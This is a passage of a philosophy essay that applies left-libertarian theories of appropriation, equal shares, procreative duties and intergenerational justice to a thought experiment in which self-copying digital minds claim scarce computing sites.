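Spafford concludes that early claimants have to leave something unclaimed. His argument assumes that people are subjected if others can stop them from appropriating, even if they could acquire property in another way. Van der Vossen could reject this assumption, because if thousands of employers are enough to protect Z, they should also protect a would-be owner who cannot appropriate and has to look for a job instead. Spafford's argument is much stronger when there are only two or three employers, and a lineage whose members all decide alike counts as one employer.

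Spafford also argues that early claimants must leave latecomers an equal share, because otherwise early claimants would have a greater right to acquire things. A concern about dependence alone does not require an equal share. If each latecomer had an enforceable right to run for half of every day, no copy could stop that latecomer from running by refusing to deal with it, even if the lineage kept all 991 sites.

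## Equal shares and who must provide for copies

Left-libertarians think everyone, including latecomers, has a claim to an equally valuable share of natural resources, not just enough to live on. If every mind gets an equal share, copies included, a lineage that holds 991 of 1,000 sites may keep about 901 of them, because most of the minds are its copies. It would get far less if each mind had to provide for its copies out of its own share.

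### The case for equal shares

Under the equal-share proviso of Steiner and Vallentyne, people may use or appropriate an unowned resource only if doing so does not disadvantage anyone whose opportunity to use resources is worth less than an equal share. The proviso concerns the opportunity people start with, so someone who squanders a fair share has no claim to another. Shares must be equal in value but need not contain the same things. A person who uses little water may burn extra oil, and someone who uses too much of both can compensate by leaving others better land or a factory.

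Steiner and Vallentyne hold that natural resources start out unowned, so people can claim them without asking permission. The resources still "belong" to everyone in the sense that people who take more than their share must compensate those who have less. Steiner and Vallentyne reject joint ownership partly because people who live at different times can never get one another's consent. In the 1,000-site example, a copy could claim site 500 without consulting the nine other founders, though it might have to pay them for it.

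Steiner and Vallentyne argue mainly that no human being made natural resources, so everyone plausibly has an equal claim to use them. They also consider a weaker rule that guarantees everyone only a decent share. Suppose nature offers enough for everybody to have a wonderful life, and one person devastates most of it but leaves the others enough for a decent life. Steiner and Vallentyne think this person has used more than a fair share. The example is convincing, but it may show only that people should not destroy what others could have enjoyed. It would be harder to condemn someone who used the same resources to run a thousand happy minds.

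Steiner also argues, in *Left-Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, that appropriating something takes away a freedom that others had, so the appropriator ends up with more freedom than they do unless they can use equivalent resources or are compensated. He would make owners pay the value of their natural resources into a global fund, which would be divided equally among everyone. Luper-Foy (1992), in *Justice and Natural Resources*, asks which freedom to appropriate would leave everyone as free as possible. He rejects "first come, first served" because it gives future generations no chance to appropriate anything.

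In the Liberty Fund discussion, Narveson objects that if the earth is open to free people, it does not follow that each is entitled to some of it. Vallentyne disagrees, but he thinks liberty alone cannot settle the dispute, because both a radical left-libertarian system and a radical right-libertarian one are compatible with the greatest equal freedom from interference. If he is right, Steiner's argument from freedom is not enough, and the case for equal shares depends mainly on the idea that nobody made the resources.

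### Arrivals that nobody chose

Steiner and Vallentyne first consider people who come into existence through natural forces, without anyone deciding to create them. Suppose natural resources are worth 90 units and ten people are alive, so each may appropriate 9 units. If twenty more people arrive, the fair share falls to 3 units, and the first ten must hand over the excess or pay for it. In general, if n people share resources worth V and m more arrive, each person's share falls from V/n to V/(n + m).

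Nobody has to set anything aside in advance. The first ten may hold all 90 units until the others come, as long as they do not degrade the units. This helps when nobody knows how many people to expect. Luper-Foy points out that a generation can decide the size of the next one but not of those after it. In a lineage that doubles every month, each generation can therefore decide the lineage's size only one month ahead.

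Here is what happens in the 1,000-site example if we recalculate the shares whenever a new mind appears and treat copies like any other arrivals.

| Month | Minds | Equal share per mind | Lineage's combined shares | Sites the lineage holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 17 | 59 | 471 | 8 |
| 6 | 73 | 14 | 877 | 64 |
| 9 | 521 | 1.9 | 983 | 512 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 991 | 991 |
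| 12 | 1,100 | 0.91 | 901 | 991 |

Until the latecomers arrive, the lineage never holds more than its members' combined shares. In month 3 it has 8 sites and could claim 471. The share of a founder that never copies itself falls from 100 sites to one in ten months. Counted this way, the equal-share proviso, which is supposed to be stricter than Nozick's, permits everything the lineage does in those ten months.

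In month 12 the lineage owes 90 sites and the nine founders together owe a little less than one, so the latecomers receive 91 in total. A copy with a single site would meet its share by pausing for about two hours and ten minutes a day. The duty also matters more among minds that need not die, since death would never free their sites for others.

### When someone chooses to create them

Steiner and Vallentyne think the rule changes when someone creates the newcomer on purpose. Suppose two people, A and B, share resources worth 60 units, so each has a right to 30. If A uses up 20 units, A cannot demand half of the remaining 40. B still has a right to 30, which leaves A with 10.

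Suppose that instead of using up 20 units, A intentionally creates a third person. If the third person had been going to arrive anyway, each of the three would have had a right to 20 units. But the second person did not choose to create the newcomer, and so keeps a right to 30. The newcomer has the same rights as anyone else, so he can also claim 30. A must therefore hand over his whole share to the newcomer.

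Steiner and Vallentyne simplify the case by imagining that new people appear fully formed, without a childhood, which is roughly true of copies, though not of human babies. They also seem right that the other person should not lose a third of his share because of A's decision.

In the 1,000-site example, each of the ten founders starts with a right to 100 sites. If creators must provide for the minds they create, the lineage has 100 sites, the same number it would have if all ten founders had copied themselves from the start. Each of its 991 members could run for about 2 hours and 25 minutes a day. The nine other founders have 900 sites for themselves and their 100 latecomers, or more than eight sites per mind.

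The result would be very different if the 100 latecomers had been certain to exist whatever anyone did. They and the ten founders would then make up 110 original claimants, with about 9 sites each. The lineage would have to fit all its copies into its 9 sites, which would give each member about 13 minutes a day.

| How we divide the 1,000 sites | Copying lineage | Nine other founders | 100 latecomers |
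|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among all 1,100 minds | 901 | 8 | 91 |
| Among the ten founders, who provide for the minds they create | 100 | 900, shared with the latecomers | Part of the nine founders' 900 |
| Among the ten founders and 100 latecomers whom nobody chose to create | 9 | 82 | 909 |

The lineage could keep its 991 sites and pay for the excess. Under Steiner's fund, it would pay rent on all of them and receive its members' portions of the fund. If every mind received an equal portion, the lineage would pay net rent on 90 sites. If the fund paid only the ten founders, the lineage would pay net rent on 891 sites, about ten times as much.

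### The second copy

A founder with 100 sites can give its first copy a full share of 100, but then has nothing left for a second. Steiner and Vallentyne's case does not raise this problem, because A has only one opportunity to create someone. They do say that when creators cannot provide for a newcomer, for instance because they are dead or too poor, the newcomer still has a right to a fair share, and everyone else must supply it.

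Suppose the first founder makes every copy itself, and the minds with sites give up equal numbers of them to provide for each new copy. When the second copy appears, the first copy and the nine other founders hold 100 sites each. Each gives up about 9 sites, so eleven minds now hold about 91 each. The lineage's total rises from 100 sites to about 182. If the founder makes k copies, the lineage ends up with 1,000k/(k + 9) sites.

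| Copies the founder makes | Sites the lineage holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 182 |
| 9 | 500 |
| 99 | 917 |
| 990 | 991 |

The founder gives up its whole share to make the first copy, but gives up nothing for later copies because it has nothing left. After 990 copies, the lineage has the same 991 sites it could have taken by arriving first. A rule that makes creators provide for their copies therefore restrains them only while they have something left to give up.

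The founder has no site by then, but its copies can give it one. According to Steiner and Vallentyne, a proviso that covers only natural resources does not limit gifts, even gifts of land. A copy could claim its share, give it to the founder and shut itself down, and the founder could repeat this as often as it liked. This would fail under another version they discuss, which also covers manufactured goods and lets people accept gifts only up to an equal share. They leave the choice open, but among minds that can copy themselves, the version that limits gifts seems clearly better.

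The nine founders cannot follow the rule either. Each of their 100 latecomers can claim 100 sites, which would take 10,000 in total. Human parents face a similar problem, since a couple with three children has only two shares to give. But few people have children in order to claim more land, whereas a lineage could make copies for that purpose and have most of the sites within a year.

### Paying with what the copies produce

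A lineage might try to provide for its copies with the wealth they create. Steiner and Vallentyne allow useful products to make up for natural resources, and copies that work could produce a great deal. But if every new mind must start with goods worth as much as 100 sites, the lineage can grow only as fast as its wealth. If its wealth grew by 10% a year, its population could double about every seven years, whereas doubling every month would require its wealth to double every month.

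Once every site is full, such wealth helps a copy with nowhere to run only if it can rent time from others.

It is also unclear how much of the wealth the lineage owns. Steiner argues that every manufactured thing has natural resources among its "ancestors", and that a title to the thing can be no better than the titles to what went into it. If the lineage has a right to 100 sites but uses 991, about nine-tenths of its output comes from sites for which it owes rent. It can offer its copies only what remains after it pays that rent.

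### Copies that ask for less

Steiner holds that anyone with a right may enforce it or give it up, so a copy could decline most of its share and settle for one site, or a tenth of one. Copies that share the founder's wish for a large lineage may be happy to do so, and 991 of them could then live on 100 sites without taking anything from the other founders.

However, a copy can agree only once it exists. If it refuses, someone has to find 99 more sites. To protect the other founders, the lineage could promise all 100 of its sites, including those that earlier copies were using, to any copy that refused. With that much at stake, minds in the lineage would probably copy themselves only if they were very sure the copy would agree.

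Another worry is that founders would have good reason to create minds that ask for very little. A mind designed to be content with 2 hours and 25 minutes a day has little choice about accepting that amount.

Some copies might need fewer resources to live equally well. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Removing the Commons* describes a proviso from the philosopher Eric Roark under which people must leave one another an equal initial opportunity for welfare. Under this proviso, if a copy could live as well on 10 sites as its founder did on 100, its fair share would be 10. The founder could then provide for ten copies instead of one, though the eleventh would raise the same problem.

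### Shares for generations and lineages

Giving shares to groups would also stop a lineage gaining from its numbers. Steiner and Vallentyne attribute such a view to the philosopher Axel Gosseries, who tentatively endorsed it in *What Do We Owe the Next Generation(s)* (2001). Suppose the first generation has ten people and the second and last has twenty. If each generation has an equal claim, the first may use up half the natural resources. Steiner and Vallentyne reply that justice holds between individuals, so each of the thirty people may use one-thirtieth, and the first generation may use only a third.

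Dividing resources equally among generations works poorly when minds can appear at any time. If all the minds that start in the same month form a generation, the 1,000-site example has twelve generations by month 12, with about 83 sites each. The only copy made in month 1 would have 83 sites to itself, while the 479 copies made in month 10 would share 83, enough for each to use a site for about four hours a day.

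Treating each lineage as a group makes more sense. With ten lineages of equal standing, each gets 100 sites however many members it has, so a lineage can't gain sites by copying. But Steiner and Vallentyne's objection still applies, because a copy in the large lineage has a tenth of a site while a founder that never copied itself has 100, and the copy did not choose to belong to a large lineage. Dividing the sites among lineages is therefore fair to the founders but can be very unfair to their copies. Dividing them among individual minds would treat the copies fairly but leave the founders with less.

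In *Theories of intergenerational justice* (2008), Gosseries also proposes a version of the proviso that does not use equal shares. He suggests that a Lockean should require each generation to leave the next at least what it would have inherited if the present generation had made no net difference, good or bad. A human generation can do this by returning its land in good order when it dies. Copies that never die keep their sites, so each month's new copies would break this condition unless they improved the remaining sites enough to make up for the ones they filled.

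This proviso and equal shares give different results when bad luck leaves someone worse off. In one of Steiner and Vallentyne's examples, two people live at different times and have 100 units of oil between them. The climate is cooling naturally, and the second person would need all 100 units to be as well off as the first is without any. On Gosseries's reading of Locke, the first person may burn 50 units, because he did not cause the cold. Steiner and Vallentyne think he must leave all 100, because the two have equally valuable shares only if he does. Similarly, if a solar storm destroyed some free sites before the latecomers arrived, the lineage would not have to make up for the loss on Gosseries's reading, but Steiner and Vallentyne would count it when working out everyone's share.

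### Who pays for other people's children

The most direct solution is to forbid minds to make copies they cannot provide for. According to Steiner and Vallentyne, nobody has a right to come into existence, so the ban would not wrong the copies that were never made. But a founder that had to give each copy a full 100 sites could make only one copy, and would then have no sites itself. No more than ten minds would ever have sites, and 990 sites would be empty.

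A looser ban would require the founder to give each copy one site from its own 100. The first lineage could then grow to 100 members, and the nine other founders could easily house their 100 latecomers. All 209 minds would have a site, and no founder would have given up sites for another's copies. This departs from Steiner and Vallentyne, because a copy would start with one site while a founder started with 100. It still seems better than the alternatives, because it removes the reward for copying and leaves no mind without a site.

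Philosophers who write about human parents have debated whether such limits are fair. In *The Value in Procreation*, Meijers (2020) describes an "anti-sharing" view that parents should bear the costs their choice imposes on others. He associates it with Eric Rakowski's *Equal Justice* (1991) and with the work of Paula Casal and Andrew Williams. If a couple who have their fair share of resources have a child they cannot afford, either the child goes without or other people must pay, and on this view the couple have treated those people unjustly. The founder that makes a second copy is in the same position.

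It is harder to say what to do about it afterwards. In a passage from *Equality of resources and procreative justice* (2004) that Meijers quotes, Casal and Williams suggest that justice to the children may forbid higher taxes on parents who ignored how having children would affect others. The parents still deserve criticism. A penalty on a lineage would likewise fall on copies that had no say in their creation, so any limit has to apply before the copying starts, as the bond that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for parents would.

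In the 2002 chapter *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, Vallentyne argues that parents' only special duty to their children is to make sure that the children's lives will be worth living. Their special duty to everyone else is to make sure that the children do not violate other people's rights or leave them worse off by changing what equality requires. On this view, a founder has not failed a copy that enjoys its two hours a day, but has failed the other founders if the copies cut their shares from 100 sites to one.

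Not all egalitarians agree that parents should pay. In *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, Olsaretti rejects as indefensible the idea that having children is like an expensive hobby, which people must fund themselves. She points out that childless people draw pensions that other people's children will pay for. If everyone shares the benefits of children, justice to parents may require everyone to share the costs.

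In the 1,000-site example, this argument depends on what the copies do for others. If the copies' work made the nine other founders richer, the nine might owe something towards the copies' upkeep. But they would have to gain a lot to make up for 99 sites each, and a lineage that mostly produced more copies of itself would give them very little. Olsaretti also assumes that each person's right to have children is limited by everyone else's equal right. A lineage that fills every site leaves the other founders no room for copies, so it exceeds that limit even if parents in general should not have to pay.

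Meijers thinks we cannot judge a limit on having children without knowing why having them matters. If having children were no more important than mountaineering or sailing, people would have to stay within their means. He argues that it has a special value, which gives society some reason to support it. Making a first copy may well have such value, but this is much harder to believe of the 990th.

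Some common objections to limits on human reproduction do not apply to copying. Meijers notes that enforcing such limits can violate bodily integrity, and that the limits affect women more than men. Stopping a mind from copying itself might only require denying it access to an empty computer.

### Does self-ownership include a right to copy?

A founder could still argue that because it owns itself, it may copy itself as it pleases. Fried (2004), in *Left-Libertarianism*, doubts that self-ownership can settle disputes of this kind. She draws on a tradition in American legal thought according to which every right for one person is a burden on someone else. If a landowner has the right to run a foul-smelling plant, her neighbours cannot stop her, even if the smell makes their land worthless. Deciding who should give way requires knowing whose interests matter more, and we cannot learn that from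 the concept of ownership. Similarly, if a founder had a right to copy itself, the other founders could not prevent their shares from shrinking.

Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka reply in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant* (2005). They admit that self-ownership is partly indeterminate, for example about how much force people may use to defend their rights, but they think its core is clear. Every act must make permissible use of everything it involves. If you own a hammer, you may use it without asking anyone, but you may not smash my car with it, because that would be using my car as well.

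This answers part of the founder's claim. Copying uses a site as well as the founder's own powers, so self-ownership does not entitle the founder to put copies on sites that belong to others. But the reply does not help with copies that start on the founder's own 100 sites. The founder and these copies use nothing that belongs to anyone else, yet each copy starts with a claim to an equal share, which the other founders may have to meet. Whether the founder may impose this burden on them is the sort of question that Fried thinks self-ownership cannot answer.

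Fried's other main charge is that left-libertarianism turns into ordinary egalitarianism, because its supporters keep adding to the list of things everyone must share. Henry George's followers would share only the value of land and other natural resources. Steiner adds the genetic information that parents pass on, and the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs includes technology and any other external means that help people pursue a good life.

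The list matters a good deal for digital minds. Suppose the first founder copies itself quickly because it has a better copying program. If the program is part of the founder, the founder need not share it. If it is an external resource, the other nine may have an equal claim to its value. The human body gives us a rough way to tell talents from possessions, but a program that one mind could hand to another in a second might be either.

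Vallentyne and colleagues answer that left-libertarianism, like liberalism, is a family of theories, and they accept that some of these are egalitarian. They think it still has a distinct subject, which is how people may come to own things that nobody made. Talented people can plausibly ask for more of what they help to produce, but talent is a much weaker reason for taking more than an equal share of unowned resources. In *Left-libertarianism, once more*, Fried (2005) stood by both of her charges.

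If fast copying is a talent, the point about talent counts directly against the lineage, since being good at making copies would not entitle the first founder to more sites than the other nine. But the point does not rule out the copies claiming shares of their own. If each copy has a claim against everyone to an equal share, the lineage can still gain more sites by having more members.

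## What is owed to minds created later

In the 1,000-site example, the 100 latecomers come into existence in month 12, two months after the lineage claimed the last free site. Someone might argue that no earlier claim could have wronged them, because they did not yet exist. Even if one could, those who came first may still have a better claim to the sites. Left-libertarians give latecomers equal shares, so their case depends on answering both arguments.

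### Rights that begin later

In *Environmental Ethics, Future Generations and Environmental Law*, the philosopher Wolf considers the simplest form of the first objection. Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek argue that only something that exists can have a property, such as being green or wealthy, and that having rights is no different. Wolf replies that an act can be wrong because it violates rights that someone will have later. In his example, Alph sets up a scheme before Beth is born to steal money that will be due to her when she reaches a certain age. After Alph has died, the money goes to his children, who have no idea that it should have been hers. Alph has done something wrong, even though Beth did not exist when he set up the scheme.

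If somebody notices the scheme and puts things right before Beth comes of age, nobody violates the right she has as an adult. The lineage is in a similar position in month 10, because it has left no room for latecomers but can still make room when they arrive.

Wolf's example removes only the objection about timing. Beth was entitled to the money, but it is still disputed whether the latecomers are entitled to any of the sites.

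Philosophers also disagree about what rights are for. On the choice theory, also called the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, which she can insist on or waive, so only a being that can make choices can have rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, this theory implies that people who will live after we are all dead have no rights against us, because they will never be able to demand anything of us. On the interest theory, a right protects an important interest of its holder, whether or not she can enforce it. Babies can therefore have rights, and so can people born in the next century, since what we do now can affect the interests they will have.

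Libertarians have nearly always preferred the choice theory. As Steiner and Vallentyne explain, if rights protected only interests, other people might be allowed to stop you smoking by force, for your own good. But they admit that the choice theory has an awkward consequence if someone sets a bomb today that is certain to kill a person who will come into existence tomorrow, already able to choose and act. Under that theory she has no rights when he sets it, yet it is at least arguable that he wrongs her. Copied minds, unlike human beings, do come into existence already able to choose and act.

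Vallentyne has proposed a compromise, on which an act violates someone's right if she validly objects to it, or if she has not agreed to it and it is against her interests. A stranger may therefore push you out of the way of a lorry you haven't seen, but may not confiscate your cigarettes. Future people have not agreed or objected to anything, so for them the compromise works like the interest theory. Under either, a claim in month 3 could violate rights the latecomers have in month 12.

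The lineage did not need to know who the latecomers would be to owe them something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a duty to leave people enough to live on depends on needs all human beings share, not on who will have them. All digital minds need somewhere to run, so the same reasoning applies to them.

### Owners who are still there

Most human latecomers are born long after the people who first claimed the land have died. Digital minds need not die, so latecomers can meet the minds that claimed the sites. Steiner and Vallentyne think such overlap makes a large difference on the choice theory. A copy that claimed a site in month 3 wronged no latecomer then, but when it turns a latecomer away in month 12, it is acting towards someone who exists.

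Whether an earlier claimant violates a latecomer's rights by keeping a site depends on whether its title still has conditions attached. If a claimant has to meet the proviso only once, when it makes the claim, the latecomer has rights over itself but finds the site already taken. Steiner and Vallentyne avoid this result by making all ownership of natural resources, even by people who bought them, depend on continuing to satisfy a proviso. Nozick's "historical shadow" has a similar effect. Without some continuing condition of this sort, latecomers have no grounds for complaint against the owner, even if it still exists when they are created.

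Overlapping lifetimes also have a disadvantage for latecomers. Steiner and Vallentyne quote the philosopher Michael Otsuka's rule that the members of each generation must ensure that, when they die, resources at least as valuable as those they acquired become unowned again. Human latecomers would therefore eventually be able to acquire resources. If the owners never die, the rule never requires them to give up any resources, and latecomers have to rely entirely on what the owners owe them while both are alive.

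Overlap does not fully solve the problem of destruction either. Suppose the lineage had burned out the 479 free sites in month 9 for a day's extra energy. The minds responsible would still be running in month 12, and the latecomers could ask them for compensation. But on the choice theory, no latecomer had a right against the burning when it happened, so it is unclear what the compensation would be for. The interest theory handles this case better, because the burning would damage interests that the latecomers have later, just as the bomb does.

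Under the choice theory, owners also benefit from never letting a latecomer start. A latecomer without a site is only a stored file. If it has never run, it has never been able to choose, so on a strict version of the theory it has no rights until somebody gives it a site, and nobody violates its rights by refusing. Dennis (2014), in *Property Rights, Future Generations and the Destruction and Degradation of Natural Resources*, points out that people who are asleep or in a coma still have rights, even though they cannot claim them. A mind that has run and then paused is like a sleeper, but one that has never run is harder to classify, since an owner could call it a merely possible mind, and nobody has a right to come into existence.

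The nine founders could avoid this by pausing for about eleven minutes each and letting every latecomer run for one minute. It would be strange if the latecomers' rights depended on whether the founders had done so, which is a good reason to prefer the interest theory or Vallentyne's compromise. But if every stored file has a right to run, a founder can create a million claims in an afternoon by filling a disk. Anyone who accepts such rights therefore has a stronger reason to require founders to provide for the minds they create.

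### Minds that exist because of the claim

Some latecomers might never have existed if the lineage had not claimed the sites, so it is hard to see how the claim could have made them worse off. This is the non-identity problem, which the philosophers Derek Parfit, Gregory Kavka and James Woodward brought to wide attention in the early 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that giving someone a flawed existence that is still worth having does not seem to harm that person, yet some acts that do this seem clearly wrong.

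In one of Parfit's examples, a community decides to deplete its resources instead of conserving them, which makes life a little better for a while and much worse for centuries afterwards. The decision also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually everyone alive owes their existence to it, and none of them can say they would have been better off under conservation. Much smaller decisions can also affect who is born. The European Commission has found that more than a million babies may owe their existence to Erasmus, its student exchange programme.

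How far this problem affects a latecomer depends on who created it. Founders outside the lineage made the 100 latecomers and presumably wanted them whatever the lineage did, so the problem barely affects these latecomers. Someone might object that if there had been free sites, the nine founders would have created their new minds earlier, and those would have been different minds. That objection is serious for human beings, because a child conceived a month later comes from different cells and, in Parfit's view, is a different person. But a digital mind that starts from a saved file may be the same mind whether it first runs in month 5 or month 12. The answer is less clear if the founders instead copied themselves as they were in month 12, because in month 5 they would have had fewer memories to pass on.

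Suppose that a member of the lineage makes a new copy in month 12 and shares a site with it. The new copy would not exist if its maker had never had a site to use, but the maker did not need to own that site. If nobody could own sites, the lineage could have spread over the same 991 sites, and the new copy could have run on any of them whose occupant had paused. The new copy can therefore complain that the lineage's ownership of the sites makes it worse off, but not about the copying that produced it.

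The problem applies fully only to minds that nobody would have made without the claim. Suppose that in month 12 the lineage designs fifty minds to look after its sites and lets each run for an hour a day. If it did not own the sites, it would have had no use for these minds and would never have designed them. As long as their lives are worth living at an hour a day, the lineage's ownership has not made them worse off.

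Nozick's proviso therefore seems to give the caretakers no protection, because it forbids only appropriations that make others worse off. Even the equal-share proviso may not protect them, since Steiner and Vallentyne call an appropriation unjust only if it "adversely affects" someone with less than an equal share. They leave the non-identity problem aside, but they could deal with it by dropping that phrase and asking only whether anyone has less than an equal share.

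Wolf thinks the problem rests on a mistake about what we owe to others. Our duties usually depend on people's roles, not their identities. A teacher has duties to her students, whoever they turn out to be, and someone who rolls a boulder down a mountain wrongs whoever is on the path below. The boulder example is imperfect, because the people on the path would have existed even if nobody had touched the boulder. Dennis argues more directly that whoever exists in the future will be entitled to an inheritance as useful as ours, rather than that conserving resources would be better for future people.

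Dennis's answer is convincing if people have such an entitlement, because someone can violate a right without leaving its owner worse off overall. A man who rescues a drowning swimmer and keeps her watch has still stolen it. But someone who agrees with Nozick that latecomers can complain only about being worse off cannot use this answer.

A less demanding answer is that nobody's life should fall below some decent level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "weak person-affecting view", under which we look at what an act has done to an actual person without asking how she would otherwise have fared. John Stuart Mill thought it wrong to bring someone into existence without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence". By that standard, the lineage may well wrong the caretakers, since a life of an hour a day could be worth living and still offer far less than other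 minds ordinarily have.

### A landlord that made its own tenant

Spafford, whose baseline is a world in which the appropriator never existed, faces the same difficulty with human parents. In *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, he holds that people come to own themselves by asserting that they do. Small children can't yet make or understand such an assertion, so on this view their bodies start out as unowned natural resources. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin had argued against Nozick that a theory of this kind might let parents own their children.

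Spafford first answers that the proviso forbids parents from owning their children. A parent who owned a child's body could forbid the child to put food in her own mouth, which would leave her much worse off. But the child would not exist without the parent, and compared with never existing, even life as a child owned by her parents might not count as a loss.

He suggests several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to say that being a slave to one's parents is worse than not existing. Another is to imagine a world with the child but without the parent, as if someone had engineered her in a laboratory. The one he finds easiest relies on his amended baseline, which keeps the benefits and costs that the appropriator has already produced. The child's life is one of those benefits, so she still exists in the baseline, where she is better off because nobody owns her.

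A copy that understands ownership can claim itself as soon as it wakes up. Even if its maker claimed it first, the maker's claim would fail for the same reason that a parent's claim to own a child does. The site the copy runs on is a more difficult case. Suppose a founder owns several sites, makes a copy on one of them and takes 99 of the 100 units of goods it produces each month as rent.

| What we compare the copy's position with | What the copy would have had | Effect of the founder's title |
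|---|---|---|
| A world with neither the founder nor the copy | No life at all | No loss, if one unit a month makes life worth living |
| A world without the founder but with the copy | An unowned site and all 100 units | A loss of 99 units a month |

Spafford's amendment seems to support the second comparison, but it keeps only the benefits that the appropriator produced before the appropriation. A child exists before anyone can claim her body, whereas the founder may have claimed the site months before it made the copy. If so, the founder produced the benefit of the copy's life too late, and the amendment does not obviously keep the copy in the comparison.

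Spafford could fall back on the comparison that removes the appropriator and keeps everyone else, however they came to exist. Or he could say that the founder has no right against this particular copy until the copy exists, and that by then its life is a past benefit. Either answer would work. If neither did, founders would have a strong reason to fill their sites with their own copies as tenants, because those copies, unlike strangers, could not challenge their titles.

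### Whether coming first earns a larger share

Wolf's *Intergenerational Justice* places Nozick among the libertarians who think that justice does not directly protect future generations. But Elliot's *Future Generations, Locke's Proviso and Libertarian Justice* (1986) argues that Nozick's theory creates extensive obligations to future people, because his proviso limits what the present generation may do with its property. Nozick's wording gives Elliot some support, since he adds "immediately or later" when he asks whether an appropriation has left people below the baseline. He may have meant only later losses to people who already exist, but he gives no reason to exclude people who come afterwards.

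Elliot, in *The Rights of Future People*, rejects the view that latecomers have rights, but only to what they find when they arrive. One good reason to reject it is that it would let earlier people decide how little later people were entitled to. The lineage could reduce the latecomers' rights to nothing by filling the last site one day before they arrived.

Dennis argues that coming earlier never justifies a larger share of natural resources. Steiner points out that nobody made these resources, and Dennis applies this point to people who live at different times. No generation has earned a larger share than another, so giving earlier people more would be arbitrary.

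Dennis illustrates this with a group of shipwrecked mariners. The current carries one of them, Roberta, to an empty island a couple of days before the rest. By the time they arrive, she has fenced in a quarter of it and sown seed there. Dennis thinks the others can accept that Roberta owns her labour and still deny that she owns the land, because she may have mixed her labour with someone else's share. A rule of "finders keepers" leaves ownership largely to luck and is especially unfair to later generations, who cannot be the first to find anything.

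The lineage might answer that its early position was not just luck, since it chose to copy itself while the nine founders chose to wait. That is a fair answer to the nine, but not to the latecomers, who could not have copied themselves in month 3 because they did not yet exist.

Dennis thinks future people are entitled to compensation instead of property, because they cannot yet use, sell or lend natural resources. People may therefore use up resources such as oil if they leave something equally useful behind, such as medical knowledge or good buildings, and he proposes a tax to pay for it. Each generation would then inherit a "Commonwealth" made up of the remaining resources and whatever had replaced the rest. But once a mind created later is running, it can do everything a property owner does, so Dennis's reason for offering only compensation no longer applies to it.

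Dennis sets changes in population aside as a "thorny" issue, which is a serious limitation here. Copies do not use up their sites, so the lineage could hand on all 991 sites in perfect condition. That might satisfy a duty to leave the next generation as a whole an equally useful inheritance, but each mind's share would shrink as the population grew. His argument that time of arrival is arbitrary supports equal shares for each mind, but he does not explain how to provide them when the number of minds keeps doubling.

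### Relying on a settled title

First comers can admit that they were lucky and still object to losing what they have, because people make plans around what they own. A copy that has held a site since month 3 may have taken on long projects, promised its time to others and passed up sites elsewhere. It would lose something it had built its life around, while a latecomer that gets no site would only miss out on something it never had. This argument from reliance is an inference that neither Dennis nor the other authors consider, but it is probably the first comers' best reply.

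It also gives latecomers a reason to respect existing titles. If every new arrival reopens who owns what, a latecomer that receives a site in month 12 may have to share it in month 13. Any system has to let somebody refuse access at some point. Schmidtz notes that even communes claim a right to exclude nonmembers.

But reliance takes time, and a fast copier's titles are very new. When the latecomers arrive in month 12, the lineage has held 735 of its 991 sites for three months or less. It might answer that three months is a long time for a digital mind. If its members think a thousand times faster than humans do, they have had the equivalent of 250 years to settle in. But they have had just as long to notice that new minds are easy to make and will need somewhere to run, so a copier is less able than other owners to claim that it did not expect more minds.

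Reliance is a strong reason not to shut down a copy that has nowhere else to run, but a weak reason to let an owner keep an empty site or collect a high rent. Even a strong reliance claim may justify only notice and compensation. Dennis points out that a government may take someone's house to build a railway if it pays the owner. Similarly, a copy that had planned to run all day might be entitled to a few months' warning before it had to share its site.

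It would be better to give the warning before anyone claimed the sites. Wolf describes a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court of the Philippines held that the constitutional right to a healthy environment belongs to future generations as well as the present one. In the 1,000-site example, the founders could have appointed a guardian in month 0 to speak for minds that did not yet exist. Every claimant would then have known that its title was subject to the latecomers' rights, and none could reasonably have relied on keeping its whole site permanently.

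### Scarcity, power and the need to cooperate

Some philosophers think that people need principles of justice only under certain conditions, which Rawls called the circumstances of justice. One condition is that nobody is powerful enough to dominate everyone else, and others can unite to block anyone's plans. Another is that resources are scarce enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but not so scarce that it breaks down. If these conditions did not hold, the lineage might claim that justice did not apply between it and the latecomers.

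Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, ask whether these conditions would hold for AI systems that counted as persons. They take their account of personhood from Rawls, on which a person needs a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI system could have both without being able to feel anything, though they do not think present systems have them.

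Such a system might not be roughly equal to humans in power, because it could easily split into many agents and could last indefinitely. It would need computing and energy instead of food and shelter. Humans need energy too, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this shared need would make humans and artificial persons depend on one another as humans do. An artificial person that needed no one's help might have no selfish reason to accept fair terms. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in a city.

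Among digital minds, the right degree of scarcity may not last long. In month 0 of the 1,000-site example, 990 sites are free and nobody needs to cooperate over them. In month 12, if all 1,100 minds share the sites equally, each can run about 91% of the time, which is a moderate shortage. If their number then doubles every month, each can run less than half the time in month 13 and less than 3% of the time in month 17.

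Power is also uneven. A single copy is no stronger than a single latecomer, but the lineage controls nearly every site, and latecomers that cannot run cannot unite against it. Steiner and Vallentyne expect overlapping generations to make bargains that benefit both sides. For example, limiting global warming might leave one generation worse off but benefit all the generations alive at the time, taken together. But latecomers have nothing to bargain with until somebody lets them run.

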